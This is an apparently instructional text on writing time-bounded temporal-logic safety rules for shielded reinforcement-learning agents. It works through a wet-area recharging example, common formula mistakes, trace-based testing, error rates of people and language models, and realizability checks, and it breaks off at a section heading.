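When the required response takes more than one step, the limit in the formula must be shorter than the deadline. One of Goodall and Belardinelli's gridworld rules requires an agent that reaches a B cell to reach an M cell and stay there for two time steps, all within ten. If "two time steps" means two positions, the formula is □(B → ◇≤9 (M ∧ ○M)). The limit is 9 because the second step in M must also fall within the ten.

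**Leaving a zone.** The formula □(h → ◇≤k ¬h) allows at most k consecutive positions in the zone, and for k = 1 it is the earlier rule □(h → ○¬h). However, an agent can leave for one step and go straight back in, so with k = 2 it may spend two thirds of its time in the zone. Adding the gap rule for uses that last several steps, with h in place of c, prevents this immediate return.

The priority rule, the last formula in the table, follows Cimatti and colleagues. It applies only when both requests arrive at the same step, so a high-priority request that comes one step later gets no preference. It also lets the arbiter serve both clients at once, because g₂ only has to be false *before* the step at which g₁ holds. A separate rule for mutual exclusion, □¬(g₁ ∧ g₂), prevents that.

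### Where the count starts, and what restarts it

In everyday English, it is unclear whether a response can occur at the same step as its trigger. *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021) distinguishes three readings of "if F, then G": G occurs at the same time as F, immediately after it, or at some indefinite later point. For the last reading, the paper uses □(F → ◇G), which a G at the same step as F already satisfies. Likewise, in the bounded version, □(r → ◇≤k g), a grant at the same step as the request counts as the response. If the grant must come at a later step, the formula is □(r → ○◇≤k−1 g).

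Small differences in wording can also change the formula. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, explain what the timing phrases mean in FRET. "Within N time units" is a deadline. "After N time units" means that the response does not occur within N units and does occur at unit N+1. Translated into steps, this is □≤N ¬g ∧ ○ᴺ⁺¹g, which requires the action at exactly step N+1. Someone who writes "the robot shall recharge after 3 steps" and means only that it may recharge from then on gets a much stricter rule than intended. If the writer gives no timing, FRET assumes "eventually", which is not a safety property.

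The same paper distinguishes two kinds of trigger. "Whenever" requires the response at every step where the condition holds. "Upon" requires it only when the condition changes from false to true. Suppose the robot is in the hazard from step 0 to step 2, and the rule is to stay away from the goal for two steps.

- With "whenever", each step in the hazard starts its own wait. The last one starts at step 2, so the robot may be at the goal from step 5. This is what □(hazard → □≤2 ¬goal) means.
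- With "upon", only the arrival at step 0 starts a wait. It ends after step 2, so the robot may go straight from the hazard to the goal at step 3.

"Whenever" is right for dirt but wrong for a machine that has to warm up. If *on* stays true while the machine runs, □(on → □≤3 ¬load) forbids loading it at any time while it is on. The intended rule is □((¬on ∧ ○on) → ○□≤3 ¬load), with on → □≤3 ¬load added in case the machine is already on at step 0.

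A repeated trigger extends a wait, but it doesn't postpone a deadline that is already running. In □(r → ◇≤k g), every request r has its own deadline, and a single grant g can answer several requests. When Lepri and colleagues check such a rule, they add a clock that measures the time since the earliest unanswered request.

A designer might also want triggers during a running wait to have no effect, but LTL can't express this in general. Suppose the wait lasts one step, starting the step after the trigger, and the trigger is true at every step. The trigger at step 0 forbids the action at step 1. The trigger at step 1 falls inside that wait, so it has no effect, and the trigger at step 2 starts the next wait. The rule therefore forbids the action only at odd steps, which is the same kind of alternation as in the earlier lamp example. A counter kept outside the formula can solve this by supplying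 a proposition, *waiting*, so that the rule becomes □(waiting → ¬c).

### Must the release happen?

Bounded until and bounded weak until are easy to confuse. Both forbid the restricted action c before the release d, but only bounded until, ¬c U≤k d, also sets a deadline for the release, ◇≤k d, as in Heim and Dimitrova's definition.

This example uses the earlier grid, with its washing station in D, and gives the robot a reward for every step it spends in the hazard B. The intended rule is □(hazard → (¬goal W≤2 wash)). It allows the robot to stay in B for any number of steps, but the robot must then keep away from C for two steps. The robot can ignore the washing station, since going to D and then to C would take five steps, and the wait would be over by then.

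If we replace W with U, the robot must be in D at most two steps after every step in B, even if it isn't going to C. D is exactly two moves from B, so the robot can spend only one step in B at a time and must then head straight for the station. If each move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the robot where it was, both moves succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. At least 19% of visits to B therefore end in a violation, whatever the controller does. If the controller has to keep the rule with probability 0.95, it can't enter B at all. With the same chance of slipping, it can keep the weak rule with certainty, because a robot that slips while moving away from C is still not in C.

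If the limit is 1 instead of 2, the controller cannot keep the strong rule after any visit to B, even on a dry floor. The rule about when to go to the goal therefore becomes □¬hazard, which bans the controller from the place where the reward is.

A rule needs the weak operator if a run in which neither the release nor the restricted action ever happens is acceptable. In the priority rule, however, such a run would leave both clients unserved. Cimatti and colleagues use the strong operator there, so the arbiter has to serve the first client in time. With the weak operator, the arbiter could make both clients wait for k steps and then serve the second client first.

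### Rules about actions

"Close the valve" is an action, but a labelling function describes states. A place can often substitute for an action, such as "at the charger" for "charging", but then an agent that merely passes through also counts as charging.

Alshiekh and colleagues avoid the substitute by having the automaton for their rule read, at each step, both the label of the current state and the action chosen there. The tank formula can therefore mention the water level, which is part of the state, as well as the actions *open* and *close*.

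If the software accepts only state labels, the writer can add a flag to the state that records whether the last action was the one in question. The flag is false at step 0 and at most doubles the number of states. It lags by one step, however, since an action chosen at step i changes the state at step i+1. Suppose that *drill* marks the action in the paired version and *drilled* is the flag. Then

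□(w → □≤k ¬drill) becomes □(w → ○□≤k ¬drilled).

Without the extra "next", the rule would count drilling one step before the trigger as a violation, and it would end one step too soon.

### How long a step lasts

A formula counts steps, and the model determines how long each step is. For example, k = 3 means three seconds in the tank but three minutes in Reed and Lahijanian's spacecraft model, which uses one-minute steps. Copying a formula unchanged between models with different step lengths therefore changes the rule.

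Converting a duration into steps also requires careful rounding. Suppose the agent observes the world every Δ seconds and the rule is □(hazard → □≤k ¬goal). If the last observation in the hazard is number i, the robot may leave just before observation i+1 and reach the goal just after observation i+k, so the real gap can be as short as (k−1)Δ. To guarantee a wait of T seconds, k must be at least T/Δ + 1. For a three-second wait, k must be 4 at one observation per second. At one observation per minute, k must be 2, which makes the robot wait at least one minute.

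Unlike a waiting time, a deadline must be rounded down to a whole number of steps. A request can arrive just after observation i−1 and first appear in observation i, and the response may come as late as observation i+k, so the real delay can approach (k+1)Δ. To guarantee a response within T seconds, k can be at most T/Δ − 1. Lepri and colleagues' breathing machine must be on again within five seconds of being turned off, which gives k = 4 at one observation per second. At one observation per minute, the limit on k is negative, so no formula of this kind can guarantee the deadline.

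These corrections apply to conditions that can change between observations. The tank's valve changes only when the controller gives a command, once per step, so a valve closed at three consecutive steps is closed for three seconds.

An event that begins and ends between two observations doesn't appear in the trace. For example, Reed and Lahijanian label a spacecraft state unsafe if, among other things, the normalised speed of its reaction wheels exceeds 1.2. With one observation per minute, the wheels could exceed that speed for 40 seconds without it appearing in the trace. Shorter steps reduce these gaps but require larger values of k. Alternatively, a sensor can record what happens between steps, so that *hazard* is true at step i if the robot was in the hazard at any time since step i−1. Lepri and colleagues' tool also visits only selected moments. They assume that the propositions in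 the formula don't change between those moments, an assumption that most of their systems satisfy.

Sometimes the steps differ in length. In *SAFEMIND*, a step is one action in a plan, so "no more than two steps after switching on the stove" sets no limit in seconds. *Control of Timed Discrete Event Systems with Ticked Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2019) treats each clock tick as a separate event and measures limits in ticks. A run consisting of a tick, some other event and another tick has three steps but only two ticks, so a limit of two ticks has not yet passed. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, instead record the real time between observations. Their formulas can then state limits in seconds, but checking them requires an automaton with a clock.

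## A worked example: collecting reward in a wet area and recharging

In the wet-area environment of Reed and Lahijanian, the agent moves in a square of the plane, with both coordinates between −2 and 2. At each step it picks one of four actions, the number that Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*, give for the same system. Each action moves the agent by its own nonlinear law, and a random disturbance shifts each coordinate by up to 0.01. Five propositions describe where the agent is:

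| Proposition | True when the agent is |
|---|---|
| r | in the reward zone |
| w | in the wet area, which contains the reward zone |
| d | in the drying area |
| c | at the charging station |
| b | on an obstacle or outside the square |

The reward zone lies inside the wet area, so the agent can't collect reward without getting wet. A trace can therefore contain {r, w} but never {r} alone.

### Why the agent would take the short cut

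The agent trains to cycle between r and c and gets no other information about the map. Its task doesn't mention water, so the task gives it no reason to avoid charging while wet, and the rule only slows it down.

Suppose the charger is two moves from the water and each visit to the reward zone takes three steps in the wet area. The direct cycle then has the trace {c}, ∅, {w}, {r, w}, {w}, ∅, {c} and takes six steps from one charge to the next. An agent that dries off by waiting needs eight. If every completed cycle earns 10 and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, repeating the direct cycle forever is worth about 11.3 and repeating the slower one about 7.6. Without discounting, the direct cycle still earns more, because the agent completes 166 cycles in a thousand steps instead of 125.

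A penalty for each step creates the same incentive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a grid-world example in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a charging station and loses 1 for each ordinary step, to encourage shorter paths. With those numbers, the agent would lose 2 points by waiting two steps.

The obstacles need their own rule for much the same reason. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) used an earlier version of this environment, a grid with coloured tiles for water, drying, recharging and lava. In one test they left out the water and drying tiles and inferred a reward function from demonstrations. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent that maximised this reward avoided the lava and recharged. When they removed one charging tile and kept the same reward and discount, the best path went through the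 lava.

The short cut is quicker, so a learner that sees a demonstrator avoid it can infer that it is forbidden. In *L\*LM* (2024), a designer tells a robot on a similar grid to avoid lava and recharge, but forgets to mention drying off. After a slip, the demonstrator detours to a drying tile, even though the direct path would have been quicker.

### Reading the formula

A wet agent may recharge only after visiting the drying area or waiting three time steps, and it must never collide with obstacles. Reed and Lahijanian's formula for this is

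□(w → ((¬c U≤3 d) ∨ □≤3 ¬c)) ∧ □¬b

and its parts mean the following:

- □(w → …): whenever the agent is in the wet area, the part after the arrow must hold, counted from that step.
- ¬c U≤3 d: the agent is in the drying area at that step or at one of the next three, and it is not at the charger before then.
- □≤3 ¬c: the agent is not at the charger at that step or at any of the next three.
- □¬b: the agent never touches an obstacle and never leaves the square.

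The English rule depends on whether the agent is wet, and an agent stays wet for a while after it leaves the water. The proposition w, however, is true only while the agent is in the wet area, so the formula uses time limits to extend the obligation from each step where w is true over the next three steps. The formula leaves out the reward zone because the zone matters only as part of the wet area.

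The two alternatives joined by "or" are exactly the two halves of bounded weak until, with ¬c for φ and d for ψ. The drying rule therefore shortens to

□(w → (¬c W≤3 d))

Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online catalogue, lists a further equivalent of weak until, ◇¬p → (p U q). With limits added, the part after w → becomes

◇≤3 c → (¬c U≤3 d)

This means that if the agent is at the charger within three steps, it must have reached the drying area no later than the charger. Some readers may find this closest to the rule as stated in English.

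For checking a trace by hand, the expanded form is the most useful:

d ∨ (¬c ∧ ○(d ∨ (¬c ∧ ○(d ∨ (¬c ∧ ○(d ∨ ¬c))))))

Each wet step creates its own obligation, which lasts at most four positions, starting at that step. If d is true at a position, that obligation ends. If d is false and c is true, the agent has broken the rule. If both are false, the obligation continues to the next position, or ends if this is the fourth.

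### Testing it on traces

Each trace below continues with empty sets.

| Trace | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {w}, ∅, ∅, ∅, {c} | kept | c is false at steps 0 to 3 |
| {w}, ∅, ∅, {c} | broken at step 3 | step 3 is the last of the four positions |
| {w}, {d}, {c} | kept | the visit to d at step 1 ends the wait |
| {w}, ∅, {w}, ∅, ∅, {c} | broken at step 5 | the second wetting starts a new wait, over steps 2 to 5 |
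| {d}, {w}, {c} | broken at step 2 | the agent dried off before it got wet |
| {c}, ∅, {w}, {r, w}, {w}, ∅, {c} | broken at step 6 | the last wet step is step 4, so the wait runs to step 7 |

In the fourth trace, the wait from step 0 is over by step 3, and the agent could have recharged at step 4 if it had stayed out of the water. The agent may move during the wait as long as it avoids the charger and the obstacles, but stepping back into the water restarts the wait.

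An agent that doesn't use the drying area can recharge four steps after its last wet step at the earliest, with three complete dry steps in between. That is a natural reading of "three time steps have passed", but not the only one. If the recharge itself may happen on the third step after the water, the limit has to be 2:

□(w → (¬c W≤2 d))

This version accepts the second trace in the table, and the results for the first, third and fifth are unchanged. It also accepts the fourth, where the agent recharges exactly three steps after the second wetting. The sixth still violates it, because the agent recharges only two steps after leaving the water.

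### Overlapping areas and other edge cases

Suppose the drying mat extends into the water, so that some positions have the label {w, d}. At such a position, d ends the wait at the very step that starts it. The trace {w, d}, {c} therefore keeps the rule, although the agent has come straight from standing in water. The overlap also ends any waits still running from earlier wet steps, so an agent that leaves the water across the mat can go directly to the charger. If that is wrong, drying should count only outside the water:

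□(w → (¬c W≤3 (d ∧ ¬w)))

The rule also allows the drying area and the charger to overlap. In {w}, {d, c}, the agent reaches both at the same step, and "until" requires ¬c only at the steps before d holds. This suits a charger with a built-in dryer that runs before the current starts. For a charger that delivers current immediately, the release condition should be d ∧ ¬c, so that an agent whose wait is still running has to dry off away from the charger first.

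Visiting a charger in the water, labelled {w, c}, breaks the rule immediately because the four positions include the wet step itself. The formula makes such a charger unusable unless it is also in the drying area.

If the agent may have left the water just before step 0, the formula needs an extra part for the start of the run, as the rule for the tank's valve did:

¬c W≤2 d

It covers steps 0, 1 and 2, the steps of the wait that would remain if the agent had been in the water one step before the run began.

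An agent that never recharges also satisfies the formula. It can sit in the reward zone until its battery is empty, with {r, w} at every step, or stay in a dry corner and do nothing. The reward must therefore give the agent a reason to recharge. The rule still allows the agent to do its task. Under a shield, Reed and Lahijanian's agent could keep visiting both r and c.

If running out of power is a safety concern, the specification can include the periodic charging rule □◇≤k c, but k must be large enough to allow for the wait. In the cycle described earlier, an agent that dries off by waiting goes seven steps without c between charges, so k must be at least 7. With k = 6, the agent would have to reach the drying area and the charger sooner than the wait allows, or give up the reward zone.

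### Changing one requirement at a time

First, suppose that drying takes two steps instead of one. The limit stays the same, and the release condition becomes two consecutive steps in the drying area:

□(w → (¬c W≤3 (d ∧ ○d)))

Now {w}, {d}, {c} breaks the rule at step 2, and {w}, {d}, {d}, {c} keeps it. In the second trace, the agent recharges three steps after the water, only one step sooner than if it had waited. A single dry step between the water and the drying area removes that advantage, because in {w}, ∅, {d}, {d}, {c} the agent recharges at step 4, when the wait is over anyway. So this small change to the rule makes the drying area nearly useless.

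Second, keep one-step drying and make the wait ten steps:

□(w → (¬c W≤10 d))

Without the drying area, the agent must now wait until eleven steps after its last wet step to recharge, which can change the route it prefers. Suppose the route through the drying area takes five steps from the water to the charger. Under the three-step rule, waiting takes four steps, so an agent trying to recharge quickly skips the drying area. Under the ten-step rule, waiting takes eleven steps, so going through the drying area saves six.

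In the original notation the limit occurs twice, and it is easy to change only one of the two. Consider both mistakes:

- (¬c U≤10 d) ∨ □≤3 ¬c changes nothing. If the agent reaches the drying area only after step 3 and avoids the charger until then, it has already satisfied □≤3 ¬c. The wait is still three steps.
- (¬c U≤3 d) ∨ □≤10 ¬c makes the wait ten steps, but a visit to the drying area counts only within three steps of the water. The trace {w}, ∅, ∅, ∅, {d}, {c} then breaks the rule, although the agent dried off before charging.

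The first mistake leaves a rule that only looks stricter, while the second at least errs on the side of caution. Neither mistake is possible with weak until, because it has a single limit.

Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, wrote their own ten-step version for the coloured grid. They were learning the robot's task from five demonstrations, and with one setting their algorithm learned only that the robot must reach a charger. The drying rule had disappeared, so they imposed it as a formula. They define it by a recursion,

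φ(a, b, k) = a ∧ (b ∨ ○φ(a, b, k−1)), with φ(a, b, 0) = a

where a is "not charging" and b is "on the drying carpet". They set k to 10 and start the recursion one step after the water. In the notation used here, their drying rule is

□(w → ○(¬c W≤10 (d ∧ ¬c)))

Watanabe and colleagues' formula differs from □(w → (¬c W≤10 d)). If the robot doesn't reach the carpet, it may not charge at any of the eleven steps after the water, so it can first recharge twelve steps after the last wet step. They describe the wait as k consecutive steps, but a ten-step wait would need k = 9 in their recursion. Their formula also forbids charging on the carpet during the wait, and it lets a robot that was dry until then charge for one step in the water. Of these differences, only the extra step of waiting can arise on their grid, because each tile has one colour and a charging tile can't also be carpet or water.

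Finally, one can remove natural drying, so that the agent must visit the drying area before recharging. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use this rule in their grid. It is the unbounded formula □(w → (¬c W d)), which the grammar with only "next" and "always" can't express. They write it with past-time operators, requiring that whenever the robot is recharging and has ever been in the water, it has not been in the water since it last visited a drying tile. Their traces have a fixed finite length, so a large enough time limit has the same effect. If every run ends by step 1,000, then under the formula □(w → (¬c W≤1000 d)) the agent can never recharge merely because enough time has passed.

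## Checking that the formula says what was meant

A formula can be well formed and still state the wrong rule, and specialists make such mistakes too. Reed and Lahijanian illustrate their bounded operators with a rule against returning too soon: after visiting p₁, the agent may not visit it again until it has seen p₂ or 10 time steps have passed. They write this as

□(p₁ → (¬p₁ U≤10 p₂) ∨ □≤10 ¬p₁)

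The formula lacks the "next" that the earlier gap rules needed, so □≤10 ¬p₁ is false at the visit itself. The "until" needs ¬p₁ at every step before p₂, so it can hold only if p₂ is already true at the step of the visit. What remains is

□(p₁ → p₂)

so the agent may be at p₁ only when p₂ holds too. If p₁ and p₂ are separate regions, the formula bans the agent from p₁ altogether, and replacing 10 by any other number changes nothing. The drying rule has the same shape but works, because its trigger w and its restricted proposition c are different.

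The repair is to start the wait one step after the visit:

□(p₁ → ○(¬p₁ W≤9 p₂))

After a visit at step i, this formula covers the ten steps from i+1 to i+10, so an agent that hasn't seen p₂ can return at step i+11. If a visit can last several steps, the trigger again has to be p₁ ∧ ○¬p₁.

The same paper has a satellite experiment with the rule "remain safe for the next two time steps". The printed formula is ○¬b ∧ ○¬b, where b marks an unsafe state. Its two halves are identical, so it covers only the next step. Covering both steps requires ○¬b ∧ ○○¬b.

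Reed and Lahijanian's software may well have used the right formula for the satellite, and the no-return rule is only an illustration. But shields built from the printed formulas would be wrong. Every trace that satisfies the printed no-return formula also satisfies the repaired one, so that shield would be too strict, and someone would probably notice that the agent never goes to p₁. The satellite's shield would be too permissive, which is harder to notice because the satellite behaves normally until it becomes unsafe at the second step.

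### How often people get formulas wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began studying such mistakes after a talk on robot planning whose short introduction to LTL contained an error. Only two people in the audience, who later co-wrote the paper, noticed it. For *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), the team asked students and researchers to translate short rules, about things like coloured lights, from English into LTL and back. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later surveyed other groups, including people at a symposium on temporal logic in AI, for *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. The first three rows below come from the 2022 paper and the other three from the later one.

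| Group | People | Wrong when writing a formula | Wrong when explaining a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students of applied logic | 57 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers who had used LTL | 29 | 28% | 15% |
| Students of applied logic, thinking aloud | 11 | 47% | 24% |
| Symposium attendees and colleagues | 24 | 34% | 20% |
| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 66% | 48% |
| Students in the same course, after the lecture | 24 | 63% | 39% |

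The groups answered different questions, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The symposium group also had to translate rules for finite traces, partly under time pressure. Still, every group made more mistakes writing formulas than explaining them.

Several common mistakes matter for time-limited rules. Some people in the 2022 surveys applied the right side of an implication to the next step instead of the current one. Anyone who reads p₁ → □≤10 ¬p₁ that way will think the wait starts after the visit and that the printed no-return formula is correct. About half of the 57 students treated "until" as weak until. The most common mistake when writing formulas was leaving out an "always", which turns a permanent rule into a rule about the first step.

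In the later surveys, Greenman and colleagues asked embedded-systems students to write a formula meaning that a red light cannot stay on for three states in a row. Eleven answers had the form □¬○○○red. These students apparently took three "nexts" to cover three steps, but the operators refer only to the third step ahead. Their formula therefore requires the light to be off from step 3 onward. A correct answer is □¬(red ∧ ○red ∧ ○○red).

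Checking someone else's formula by reading it is also unreliable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* using signal temporal logic, a language for rules about measured quantities over time. They showed 62 participants, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, positions in a game of capture the flag between robots on a grid. Each position came with a specification, and participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win. They could answer yes, no because no plan satisfied the specification, or no because a plan could satisfy it and still lose. On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would average 33%.

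Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about ones that allowed a losing plan, which a safety review most needs to catch. Rewriting the formula as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The task was hard because participants had to consider all possible plans at once, and a single trace is easier to judge. Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs next to a specification, and asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving one.

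### How often language models get them wrong

A language model can draft the formula from an English requirement. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) reports that only large cloud models reach usable accuracy without extra training for the task. The paper used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as reference points.

Translation accuracy varies greatly between requirements. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested six models on 15 requirements, giving each model five attempts per requirement. Overall, about 75% of first attempts were correct. All attempts were correct on two requirements, but on the hardest one only 17% of first attempts were correct, and four of the six models failed all five times.

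*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that translation succeeded less often as the formula and its automaton grew and as the temporal operators became more deeply nested. The length of the English text had a less consistent effect. Writing out a time limit in plain LTL adds both size and nesting, since □≤10 alone takes ten nested "nexts", so it seems sensible to ask a language model for the bounded operator and let an ordinary program expand it.

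Correct syntax is poor evidence of correct meaning. In *LTLGuard* (2026), a small model, Mistral-7B, produced valid syntax 10% of the time. Tools that enforce the grammar and supply relevant examples raised this to 93%, but the share of formulas with the right meaning rose only from 7% to 39%. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a specialised translator whose outputs go through automatic checks. Of its outputs, 86.2% were well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended formula. So at least 58% passed all three checks but were wrong.

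Errors can also arise in linking words to propositions. *GinSign* (2025) evaluated an older translator, Lang2LTL, on rules from three domains. Lang2LTL got the structure of every formula right, but when each proposition also had to match the right item in the system, accuracy fell to 74% for traffic lights, 59% for search and rescue, and 39% for a warehouse. In the wet-area example, a similar error would be to write □(w → (¬c W≤3 d)) correctly but attach d to the wrong region.

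### Traces on either side of the limit

The easiest check is to write a few short traces, decide whether the rule should allow each one, and then evaluate the formula on them. Deciding first helps because people tend to approve whatever result the formula gives. A small program should do the evaluation, since people also make mistakes when they evaluate formulas by hand.

The most useful traces fall just on either side of the time limit. For the no-return rule, one trace has a second visit at step 10, the last forbidden step, and another has it at step 11, the first allowed step. In the table, the exponent on ∅ is the number of empty sets in a row, and each trace continues with empty sets after the part shown.

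| Trace | Intended rule | Printed formula | Repaired formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p₁} | allows | rejects | accepts |
| {p₁}, ∅⁹, {p₁} | forbids | rejects | rejects |
| {p₁}, ∅¹⁰, {p₁} | allows | rejects | accepts |
| {p₁}, ∅⁸, {p₂}, {p₁} | allows | rejects | accepts |
| {p₂}, {p₁}, {p₁} | forbids | rejects | rejects |

The printed formula rejects all five traces, so only the ones that the rule should allow reveal the mistake. The printed formula for the satellite instead wrongly accepts ∅, ∅, {b}, where the satellite becomes unsafe at step 2, and no trace that the rule should allow can reveal this. A test set therefore needs both traces that the rule should allow and traces that it should reject.

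Writing the traces in pairs that differ in one respect also makes the cause of a wrong verdict easier to find. The second and third traces differ only in the length of the gap, and the second and fourth only in the visit to p₂.

The same method works for formulas written by a machine. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that supplies satisfying and violating traces for its English rules. A program can then reject a bad translation without a human reviewer.

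### Rules that hold for the wrong reason

A rule of the form □(trigger → …) holds on every trace in which the trigger never occurs. The rule then holds *vacuously*, and a thousand test runs without a violation are no evidence that the agent waits as required. The trigger may never occur because the agent can't reach the trigger region, or because a labelling error makes the proposition false everywhere. The formula itself can also be the cause. For example, if the two regions are separate, an agent can satisfy the printed no-return rule only by staying away from p₁.

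Before training, one can check for such problems with a model checker, a program that searches all runs of a model. It should find a run that satisfies the formula and contains the trigger. For a waiting rule, the run should also contain the restricted action after the wait. If no such run exists, the formula or the model needs correcting. After training, one can count how often the trigger occurred in the test runs and report that number next to the number of violations. Reed and Lahijanian's shielded agent could keep visiting the reward zone, so the drying rule did apply.

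Another test is to delete or change one part of the formula and see whether its meaning changes. If it doesn't, that part does no work, and the writer presumably included it for a reason. This test catches both misprints:

- In □(p₁ → (¬p₁ U≤10 p₂) ∨ □≤10 ¬p₁), one can delete □≤10 ¬p₁ or change either 10 to 1,000, and the formula still means □(p₁ → p₂).
- In ○¬b ∧ ○¬b, one can delete either half.

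By contrast, every part of the drying rule is necessary. Removing □≤3 ¬c would make the formula reject an agent that dries off by waiting, and removing ¬c U≤3 d would make it reject one that recharges immediately after visiting the drying area.

### Comparing two formulations

Someone who writes the rule a second time, preferably without looking at the first formula, will often make different mistakes. One way to get a really different version is to describe the forbidden event instead of the permitted behaviour. For the no-return rule, the agent must never be at p₁ and then, within the next ten steps, be there again without having seen p₂ by then:

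□¬(p₁ ∧ ○(¬p₂ U≤9 (p₁ ∧ ¬p₂)))

This is equivalent to the repaired formula by the negation law for weak until. A tool can confirm the equivalence by searching in both directions for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other, and it returns such a trace if the formulas differ. For example, comparing the new version with the printed formula can return {p₁} followed by empty sets, which is a single visit and nothing else. Anyone who knows the intended rule can say, without reading either formula, whether it allows a single visit.

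Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, turn this idea into a way of finding the formula in the first place. Their program keeps a large set of candidate formulas and picks two that disagree on some trace. The user only has to say whether that trace is acceptable, and the program then discards every candidate that gives the wrong verdict. One of their examples is a delivery robot that must deliver each object before it picks up another:

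□(pickup → ○(¬pickup U deliver))

This formula has the same shape as the repaired no-return rule, with a "next" between the trigger and the wait. Another of the program's candidates only required a delivery at some point after each pickup. The trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver} satisfies that candidate but violates this formula, so the user's "no" to the trace ruled the candidate out.

In tests on 36 formulas, the program found all of them when it compared all the remaining candidates. When any trace was possible, it needed an average of 6.2 answers beyond the ten initial traces. Another program answered in place of a user in these tests, but real people will sometimes give a wrong answer. The method also uses finite traces, so a run that ends before the delivery counts as a violation.

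A published formula can serve as the second version. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) includes a no-return rule that requires an agent in region r to stay out of r during the interval [1,i]. The interval starts at 1, so it leaves out the step of the visit. In the notation used here, with i = 10, the rule is □(r → ○□≤9 ¬r), which is the repaired formula without the early release.

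A comparison can also reveal that the English descriptions disagree. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, simulate a drone that has to avoid four circular zones. Let z be true when it is inside one of them. Their appendix contains three different rules:

| Description | Formula | {z} | {z}, ∅, {z} |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone cannot cross the zones | □¬z | rejects | rejects |
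| It does not stay in a zone for more than one consecutive step | □(z → ○¬z) | accepts | accepts |
| At most one of any five consecutive steps is in a zone | □(z → ○□≤3 ¬z) | accepts | rejects |

The third rule is the mathematical constraint printed in the appendix, and the second is the appendix's explanation of it in words. The constraint is stricter than the explanation because it also forbids returning after one, two or three steps outside. A logic tool cannot determine which one the designers wanted.

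### Making sure that a safe action always exists

A formula can express the intended rule and still be impossible to keep. Suppose the floor consists of ten regions and Kim and colleagues' rule, with i = 10, applies to all of them. The agent must move to a new region at every step, so it has none left after ten steps. Some traces satisfy the formula, such as the one with only empty sets, but the agent can't produce them because it is always in some region.

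A specification is *realizable* if the controller can keep it whatever the environment does. This is stronger than being satisfiable, which only requires one good run, possibly with the environment's help. Rodríguez and colleagues give a small example in which the environment picks an integer x at every step and the controller answers with an integer y:

- If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1.
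- If x is 2 or more, the current y must be below x.

If the environment always picks 5, the controller can answer 0 forever. But if the environment picks 1 and then 2, the second y must be above 1 and below 2, and there is no such integer.

Kim and colleagues call a shield *proper* if it can always offer a safe action. They tested a robot that steers by distance sensors through unknown surroundings. The robot had to avoid collisions and could not repeat a recent action in the same position, a rule meant to stop it from going in circles. A program divided the possible actions into cells and treated actions in the same cell as identical. With a memory of 100 steps and 3 cells, the shield ran out of safe actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. This happened in 30 episodes with 5 cells and in none with 30 cells.

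A formal check before deployment showed that even the version with 30 cells was unrealizable. Situations without a safe action still existed, but none of the 500 episodes had reached one. If the episodes are independent, 500 without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure in about one episode in 170. The formal check may never finish for rules that combine real numbers with memory, so Kim and colleagues use only rules for which the program can work out the relevant part of the next state from the current state and action.

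A realizable formula still needs the vacuity check. In the six-cell grid, the washing rule with bounded until and a limit of 1 is realizable, but only because the robot can stay out of the hazard. Searching for a run that contains the trigger reveals this.

A complete strategy for the environment would show the designer why a specification is unrealizable, but such strategies are often too large to read. Rodríguez and colleagues look for the shortest explanation instead. Their program writes out the specification for the first k steps and uses a solver to look for a sequence of environment moves that violates it however the controller responds. It starts with k = 1 and increases k until it finds one. For the integer example, it finds nothing at k = 1 and returns "1, then 2" at k = 2.

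Such a fixed list doesn't always exist, because sometimes the environment can force a violation only by reacting to the controller. The program can therefore also search for explanations in which each environment move depends on earlier controller moves. For the drone, where the environment controls the wind, both searches succeeded. The fixed list showed that the wind was too strong. The other explanation relied on wind that reversed direction from one step to the next, which the designers could rule out as unrealistic.

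The first problem follows from the drone's description. In one step, the drone can move itself by at most 0.5 along each axis, while the wind can move it by up to 0.6. A steady wind can therefore push it at least 0.1 further along an axis at every step, whatever the drone does. Allowing one step inside a zone hardly helps, because the same wind can keep the drone from getting out again. The designers have to build a stronger drone or, only if it is true where the drone will fly, assume weaker wind.

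Long time limits make these explanations slow to compute, because a violation may take many steps to produce. On a set of industrial specifications, the faster of Rodríguez and colleagues' two methods searched for fixed lists of up to 100 moves in 8 to 14 seconds, after a few seconds of preparation. Searching for explanations that react to the controller took 6 to 89 minutes for 10 steps, and half of the searches over 20 steps produced no result.

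## Compiling the formula into an automaton, and what large bounds cost

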